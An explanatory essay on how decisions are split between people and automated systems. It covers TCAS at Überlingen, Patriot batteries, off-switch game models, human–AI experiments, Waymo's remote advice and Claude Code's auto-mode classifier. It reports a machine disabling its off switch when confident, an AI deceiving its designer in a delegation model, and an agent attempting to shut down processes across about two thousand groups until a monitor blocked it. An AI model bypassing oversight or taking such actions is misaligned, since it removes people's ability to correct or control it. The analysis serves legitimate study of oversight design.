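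The controller was alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning on his radar, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know it was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but the line was down.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
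|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic to both crews |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev has begun its descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
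| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

A pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller. If both had followed the same one, they would probably have avoided the accident. TCAS had given them opposite manoeuvres. The controller's order came too late to keep the normal distance between the aircraft, but BFU found that it would still have averted the collision if the Boeing had not also descended in response to TCAS.

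### Which order came first

The Boeing's crew had learned never to manoeuvre against TCAS. According to the Tupolev's manual, carrying out the controller's orders correctly was one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS was an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when the two conflicted, except in an emergency.

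Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, was little better. According to BFU, ICAO had addressed TCAS in several places, but the passages were incomplete and partly contradictory. One document warned pilots against moving in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but placed the warning among technical specifications. Another left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, gives a less exact account, in which ICAO's rules are silent on a conflict between TCAS and a controller, while American rules put TCAS first.

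There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

In the last half-minute, TCAS had much better information than the controller. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so they came more than four kilometres closer between updates. He could not have seen that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. The pilots had no better basis for a decision, because in the dark and at that speed they could not rely on seeing and avoiding the other aircraft.

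A few minutes earlier, the controller was better placed than TCAS to decide. He could see where both aircraft were going and could have separated them with one ordinary instruction, whereas TCAS can only instruct crews to climb or descend. The controller should therefore have authority until TCAS issues an instruction, and crews should follow TCAS from then on.

Such a handover works only if everyone knows that it has happened. ICAO's rules already required controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Boeing's report came 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, partly because the radio channel was busy, and another call drowned it out. BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

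In October 2002 BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous. By the time the final report appeared, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol held that TCAS took precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. TCAS can fail, and each airliner carries only one unit. But when a safe manoeuvre depends on two crews moving in opposite directions, it is safer for both to follow one slightly worse authority than for each to choose between two good ones.

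### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News reported that in a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the system's radar.

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them largely by how they fly. It also sends coded signals that friendly aircraft should answer, and shows the crew the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. The system misclassified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the aircraft's change of course would probably have changed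 its classification.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and described three shortcomings in its public summary. The friend-or-foe signals worked very badly, as they had in many training exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained the crews to trust its software. The task force cautioned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

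The Patriot crews could intervene, but in practice the software had most of the authority. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing saying that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of their skills in tracking ordinary aircraft had deteriorated. On USS *Vincennes*, the computer had the right altitude and the crew misread it, so telling operators always to trust themselves would not be a good rule either.

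The software's error rate depends greatly on whether one counts observations or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 batteries may have observed them millions of times. If there were two million observations, two mistakes would be an error rate of one in a million. But the Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. Adding the two aircraft makes eleven engagements, of which two, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage for engagements that hit friendly forces.

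The automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew would have no time to study each target and waiting could let a missile through. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so a rare error became a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired a hundred missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 per cent of engagements. All nine Iraqi missiles were ballistic, so if the count of eleven engagements is complete, the Tornado was the only target that a Patriot engaged as a radar-homing missile.

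The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This would help a crew that had time to wait or had information the software lacked. It would add little for an isolated crew looking at the same wrong icon, because they would have no independent basis for rejecting the software's decision. The board also recommended repairing the friend-or-foe signals, connecting the batteries better and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. These measures deal with that problem more directly, and they would also help in a heavy attack, when the system would have to work mostly by itself.

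### When a person should overrule the machine

Speed was the best reason for giving each of these machines its authority. Whether a person should have been able to overrule it depended on what they could find out in the time left and on the consequences of stopping.

| Decision | Could a person have known better in time? | What stopping or holding would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a stray rocket | Seldom | Wreckage, if possible over empty sea |
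| Shutting down *Challenger*'s engines on the pad | Not needed | A crew on the ground |
| Shutting down a second engine in flight | Yes, from the other engine readings | A shuttle that might not reach orbit |
| Following TCAS | No, in the last half-minute | Two aircraft still closing |
| Firing a Patriot | Sometimes, by waiting | A friendly aircraft spared, or a missile still on its way |

A designer who makes a machine stop whenever its data are unclear is assuming that stopping is safe. Shutting down the engines was safe on the pad but not five minutes into the flight. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and an air-defense battery that holds its fire may lose its radar. Even destroying a rocket is a safe default only when nobody is on board or the crew's capsule can get clear first.

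A person's right to overrule the machine also needs a time limit. Howard could use hers because she had some warning and was watching readings that the shutdown rule ignored. The Zurich controller had a similar advantage until TCAS issued its instruction, then lost it within seconds. After that, a second instruction from the controller could only do harm, because the Boeing's crew were already following the one from TCAS.

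## Models and experiments on dividing decisions between people and AI

The shuttle's engine computers and the Patriot batteries applied rules written by engineers, no matter how doubtful the case was. An AI model trained on data can usually attach a probability to its answer, so a designer can let it decide the cases where that probability is very high and pass the rest to a person. This works only if the model's probabilities are about right and the person adds useful information.

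### A machine that can wait for a verdict

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine designed to do what is best for one person without knowing exactly what that is. The machine can act at once, which bypasses the person and amounts to disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can propose an action and wait for her to allow or stop it.

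Suppose the machine estimates a 0.7 chance that the action is worth +100 to her and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −150. Acting is then worth 70 − 45 = 25 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. Waiting for such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, because she stops the machine only when stopping is better.

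If she gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, waiting is worth

70(1 − ε) − 45ε = 70 − 115ε

This beats acting if ε is below 45/115, or about 0.39. Even a fairly poor supervisor is worth consulting when the machine is this uncertain, but she has to be much better to be worth consulting when it is confident.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which acting is better |
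|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 25 | 70 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 75 | 90 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 87.5 | 95 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 97.5 | 99 | 1.5% |

If the person sometimes made mistakes, a completely certain machine would act. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a version of the problem in which the machine learns the person's preferences from what she communicates. If she sometimes errs, the machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

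The danger is an overconfident machine. Suppose it estimates a 0.95 chance that an action is good when the true chance is 0.7, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine acts, which is worth 25, when waiting would have been worth 58.5. If it instead estimates 0.7 when the true chance is 0.95, it waits and gets about 85 instead of 87.5. Underconfidence does far less harm than overconfidence in this example, but only because asking the person carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a machine that overstates its uncertainty produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

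Real people make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that a person errs less when more is at stake. They also gave the example of a toddler in a driverless car, who shouldn't have an off switch at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the machine's best choice for any belief it holds and any pattern of human error. In the original model, the person's verdict is also the machine's only source of information about what she wants. A machine that could find out some other way might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide.

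### When the machine has information the person lacks

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a machine may do better not to wait for the person's decision, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its aims.

The main example is a computer program that deletes files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI assistant knows which version the code it has obtained is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

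| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth +2. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. This policy loses value because the user with version 1.0 also refuses the old code, which would have worked.

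The assistant can avoid this by running old code without asking and waiting only when the code is new. The old code then yields +3 or −1, the user with version 1.0 still stops the new code, and the average rises to 7/4. If the assistant made every decision itself, the average would be 1/2, because it could not tell when new code would crash the computer.

A better solution is for the assistant to tell the user which kind of code it has. She then knows everything, refuses two of the four combinations, and gets an average of 2 while making every decision herself. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine that can pass on everything it observes loses nothing by always waiting. Jensen and Meckling described firms as facing the same choice between moving information and moving authority.

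Partly improving the user's information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the best average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but achieving it requires the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues found that adding a limited channel for messages can have the same effect. They caution that the arrangement with the highest payoff isn't always the one to choose, since a payoff table may leave out some of what people care about.

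### Delegating to an AI whose aims are uncertain

The off-switch models assume that the machine is trying to help. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) considered a designer who can control what information an AI receives but doesn't know whether it is trying to help or to do harm.

Suppose that 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the designer treats nobody. She could give the AI a fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and ask what share of each group needs treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and a helpful AI reports this, which is worth 0.4. At worst, a harmful AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. She can't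 detect the lie because two-thirds of 60 is 40, which matches the known total. She treats everyone in the larger group and gets −0.6. Sharing the fact is better than withholding it only if she puts a weight of more than 0.6 on the best case.

She can also share less information with the AI. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the fact she shares picks out only 1 per cent of them, a harmful AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. The possible benefit shrinks by the same proportion. This is delegation within limits, where the limit is on which patients the AI can tell apart.

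Such a limit makes sense because an AI can be useful in a narrow role without perfect aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating a particular kind of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI is accurate enough or can reach enough opportunities that the principal can't. Handing over every decision is much harder to justify because, even when the two share the same values, the principal must be willing to adopt the AI's expectations completely.

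These calculations depend on judging the AI's aims correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people expect AI to choose as humans would, and in particular as they themselves would. Someone who wrongly expects this may delegate a decision she should have kept.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether experts can combine an AI's information with their own. They recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Each worked in four settings: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The AI's training data included about 250,000 X-rays but no clinical histories.

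The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet showing them the predictions did not improve their average performance. Showing them the clinical history did. (Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.)

The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure also did better with the predictions, while those who were confident did worse.

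Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Of the two mistakes, only counting the same evidence twice can make good advice harmful, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction.

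Suppose a launch has an even chance of being sound, and a technician's gauge reading doubles the odds, raising the probability to two in three. If a sound launch gains 100 and an unsound one loses 300, launching is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.75, so she should hold. An AI then also reports two in three. If it used different data, the odds double again and the probability rises to 0.8. Launching now has an expected value of 20, though neither report alone justified it. If the AI used the same gauge, the probability is still two in three and the expected value of launching is −33, but a technician who doesn't realize the gauge was shared will launch anyway.

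Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a general model of this mistake. The benefit of giving someone an AI's advice is the value of what it adds to her knowledge, minus the harm from the way she misuses it. The best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information she already has:

- With little overlap, she does better with the advice even if the AI is weak.
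- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her worse, and she should see its advice only once it is good enough to outweigh the double counting.
- With a lot of overlap, she should decide alone until the AI is better than she is, and then the AI should decide alone.

In all three cases, the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, though training might help them learn. The radiology experiment found that most cases were best decided by either a radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist who could see the AI's predictions. Another remedy, which Moehring suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, is to train the AI on information that people are not already using. Such an AI might score worse by itself and still be more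 useful to a radiologist.

### Fact-checkers with the last word

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied people who could overrule an AI. Participants in an online experiment classified statements as true or false. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true, and the participant made the final decision.

The economists first measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. They used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tested all five. The plan for this second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 people to judge eight statements each under every arrangement. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

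When the AI was confident, people with the last word were less accurate than the AI alone. If a well-calibrated AI gives a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, accepting its answer is right 95 per cent of the time, and people lost accuracy by overruling it too often. They trusted the AI about as much as they should have but trusted their own judgement too much. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, the experts put too little trust in the AI, so one kind of training may not help everywhere.

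In the best arrangement, the AI decided when it was confident, and people judged the statements it was uncertain about. This did significantly better than letting the AI decide everything, so people knew something useful. But when people judged only the uncertain statements, showing them the AI's probability made almost no difference.

If a person has to make every decision, as the public may prefer for some tasks, the results favour showing her the AI's assessment, because people did significantly better with it than without it. Three grades of advice, equivalent to red, yellow and green, worked almost as well as exact probabilities. In the earlier model of yes-or-no advice, adding a third grade also helps someone who has information of her own.

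Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would give people a much smaller share of the statements than with GPT-4o, though still a substantial one, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

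### Whether people keep trying

People who work with a good AI may also stop investigating on their own. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. In the model, an AI does the principal's part of the investigation and finds the principal's best project with probability E. A human subordinate chooses how hard to look for projects, and the principal chooses whether the subordinate or the AI has authority.

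A good AI discourages the agent from working, just as a well-informed principal did in the original model, so a better AI can leave the principal worse off. In the earlier example, she got 0.90B (90 per cent of her best possible gain, B) when she never knew the answer, but only 0.73B when she knew it half the time. An AI that has authority and succeeds half the time lowers her payoff in the same way. It has to succeed about 89 per cent of the time for her to be as well off as she was without it. If the agent kept working as hard as before, the AI that succeeds half the time would raise her payoff to 0.95B.

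Athey and colleagues conclude that the principal may sometimes want an AI that is less reliable than it could be. When the subordinate has authority, she may even want an AI that is biased against him, so that he works to avoid relying on it. But she should give the AI authority, however hard the subordinate would work, if its probability of finding her best project exceeds α, the share of her best gain that she gets from his favourite project.

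An early experiment suggested that this loss of effort could be large. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' math ability. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

The fact-checking experiment also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on their accuracy. The benefit of a more precise assessment outweighed the lost effort, so there was no reason to make the assessment vaguer. But checking a statement online is a short task, so we can't infer from it how alert a person would be after months of watching a system that almost never fails.

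### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations according to Martech Zone.

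The combination can count as a loss even when the AI helps people. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 90 per cent and the two together 85 per cent, the AI has helped the people a great deal, but the combination is still less accurate than the AI alone. That is the right comparison for choosing who should decide, provided that the AI is allowed to decide alone.

The results behind the averages varied widely by task. Combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making and showed more promise in creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024). They also did better when people alone could outperform the AI. People who are better at a task are probably also better at judging when to accept the AI's answer, but a comparison across many different experiments can't establish that this is the reason. If the pattern holds, combined decisions will tend to lose their advantage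 as AI improves. The fact-checking estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest this.

### How selective an override has to be

A person with the right to overrule a machine will correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its correct answers. Suppose a machine says "go" and is right with probability a. The person stops a fraction r of the bad operations and a fraction s of the sound ones. Her right to stop them improves the average result if

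(1 − a)rL > asG

which means that r/s has to exceed aG/((1 − a)L). If she can also turn a "hold" into a "go", and the machine's "hold" is right with the same probability, G and L change places. The table shows how many times more often she has to intervene when the machine is wrong than when it is right, for a gain of 100 and a loss of 300.

| Share of the machine's answers that are right | To justify stopping a "go" | To justify launching after a "hold" |
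|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 times | 12 times |
| 90% | 3 times | 27 times |
| 98% | 16 times | 147 times |

Here, launching wrongly does more harm than stopping wrongly, so a right to stop is much easier to justify than a right to launch. The reverse would be true if stopping wrongly did more harm.

A person who improves results when working with one machine can worsen them when working with a better one. Suppose she stops 30 per cent of bad operations and 5 per cent of sound ones. If the machine's "go" is right 90 per cent of the time, her interventions add 4.5 to the average result. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, they subtract about 3, even though her accuracy is unchanged.

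Private information makes a high ratio possible. If a person has a separate reading that is right 90 per cent of the time, and she objects whenever it disagrees with the machine, she objects to 90 per cent of the machine's mistakes and 10 per cent of its correct answers, which is a ratio of nine. If she studies the same data as the machine, she will tend to miss the same faults, and her objections will mostly reflect her own errors. The patients' clinical histories gave the radiologists useful private information, while a second look at the X-ray mostly repeated what the AI had already used.

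This ratio is hard to measure in a real go/no-go decision. When the task is to judge whether a statement is true, a researcher can check both the AI's answer and the person's, but a team that stops a launch may never learn whether the rocket would have flown safely. Researchers could instead run simulated countdowns with known faults and have people record their verdicts before they see the AI's.

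## Driverless cars, software agents and weapons

A driverless car must constantly decide whether to go or wait, such as at junctions, behind parked lorries and beside school buses. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, leaves nearly all of these decisions to the car and employs remote staff to answer the questions it sends them. AI agents that write software often work the same way, with the user answering their questions. A weapon that has lost its radio link may be unable to consult a human.

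### Remote advice for a driverless car

Waymo (2024) compared its arrangement to phoning a friend. When the software can't interpret something, it sends a question to a remote worker and keeps driving while it waits. The company gave more detail in a February 2026 letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other replies from the industry. The remote staff answer specific questions, such as whether the cabin is clean or which path leads round an obstacle, but they don't watch the cars. The software can reject their suggestions, and it resolves most questions itself before anyone replies.

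Waymo has delegated the driving to the car, with remote staff as advisers. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. The staff take longer than that to respond, and there are few of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

The car's authority to reject advice doesn't prevent every mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from US accident investigators, the car sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms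 were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raised the possibility that the worker lacked an American driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The first seems unlikely because the worker was in Michigan, and the second because the car was standing still. The report also questioned, with good reason, the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Software can reject a suggested path when the car's sensors show a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting a worker's answer to a question that the sensors had not settled.

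A stricter rule would allow for the unequal harm of the two errors. Suppose the software puts the chance that passing is safe at 50 per cent, and a remote worker is right 98 per cent of the time. After the worker answers "No", that chance rises to 98 per cent. If passing a loading bus does a thousand times as much harm on average as a needless wait, the car should pass only when the chance is above 99.9 per cent, so it should stay where it is. If a second, equally accurate worker independently gave the same answer, the chance would rise to about 99.96 per cent, which is enough for the car to pass.

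### The San Francisco power cut

Asking remote workers for help works well as long as few cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm before they crossed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, that the requests came in a spike, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

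City officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure almost certainly refers to stops, because Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

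A small precaution can immobilise much of a fleet, as an invented example shows. Suppose 800 cars share 70 remote workers and each answer takes 20 seconds, so the staff can give 210 answers a minute. If a moving car has a question every ten minutes, the fleet sends fewer than 80 a minute and the staff can keep up. If it reaches a dark signal every minute and always asks, each car will wait nearly three minutes for an answer and stand still about three-quarters of the time. With twice as many staff, it would stand still for almost half the time. If cars asked at only one dark signal in ten, there would be no queue.

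In the off-switch game, a machine loses nothing by waiting for an answer. In San Francisco, driverless cars waiting for answers held up traffic for seconds on an ordinary day and for minutes during the power cut, so they should have sent requests less readily as the queue of requests grew.

Waymo changed the procedure along these lines. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals do not need to contact anyone. Jensen and Meckling would call the power cut general knowledge, because one short message conveys it. The traffic at each junction is specific knowledge, which the car there already has.

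It is harder to tell how well the cars handle dark junctions without help. The 7,000 crossings seem to include some that staff had confirmed, and all seven companies in the senator's investigation refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. A regulator would also need to know how often remote answers corrected the car and how often they misled it.

### When a stopped car is in the way

The designers of the confirmation check seem to have assumed that a stationary car is safe. At least three cars hindered the emergency services that evening, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative told state regulators in January that there had been a "small number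 of instances". The number was probably small, but one blocked fire engine can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary delays.

The firefighters had the information but no quick way to pass it on to Waymo. Dispatchers rang the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, resorted to texting the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's chief executive. He sent one message, about a fire engine, at 5.46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m., but at about 8.30 p.m. the mayor was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

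Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Better driving software would not have got the telephone answered, and no single car could detect that hundreds of others were sending the same query. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent.

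Waymo's interests also differ somewhat from the city's. The company can expect much of the blame if one of its cars hits someone, but other road users suffer most of the harm when a car blocks a street. A company in that position will tend to make its cars stop too readily and employ too few people to get them moving again, which is a reason for outsiders to set minimum standards. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

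*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing the traffic. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) places the construction-zone encounters on Highway 101. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the regulator found that its cars were still entering construction zones.

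Remote advice offers little protection here. A car that hasn't recognised a closure won't request advice about it, and a car that stops in a fast lane to wait for a reply creates a new danger. The regulator's limit avoids both problems by keeping the cars off freeways, but it also prevents many trips that would have been safe.

Waymo replies that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars have had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. This is the company's own figure, and even if it is right, it averages over all kinds of road. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unsafe at roadworks, so it makes sense to restrict the cars there while letting them continue on ordinary streets. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, and California's restriction will last until the company shows that its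 cars respond safely to such hazards.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve each action. The user could therefore veto any step, and it was reasonable to expect users to catch the dangerous ones.

Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming exercise. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then put the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automatic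 classifier reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky. The company's published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to consent would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the testers' veto added almost nothing. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. They also grew less attentive, blocking about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is reasonable because the two parties share interests. That reason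 doesn't apply here, since a dangerous command benefits neither party.

The test probably overstates the difference, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose than real users. The post also does not give the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless commands. Without it, the 89 per cent is hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts its customers less.

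A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

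Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. Restricting access has an advantage over both kinds of review because it prevents an agent from leaking a protected file even when the reviewer misses a dangerous command.

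### Where a user's judgement helps

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher share than for single commands. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference is consistent with where the relevant information lies. The user knows what the work is for and which files matter. The classifier can quickly check what a command will do, which many users can't tell from one line of code. It is therefore sensible to ask the user about the plan and leave routine commands to the classifier.

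Experienced users had moved in this direction before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

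Interrupting an agent is a good substitute for approving its actions only if its mistakes take effect slowly or can be reversed. A user who sees an agent spend twenty minutes on the wrong approach can stop it and lose little, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic's post on auto mode mentions a session in which the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs, but the classifier blocked it first.

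In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Asking a person about only those would mean about 8,000 requests, or one for every 125 actions. Someone who had to answer so rarely would be more likely to read each request properly, but could also become inattentive, and the data can't show which effect is stronger. Anthropic's AI model also classified the actions, and the company couldn't inspect the underlying records by hand.

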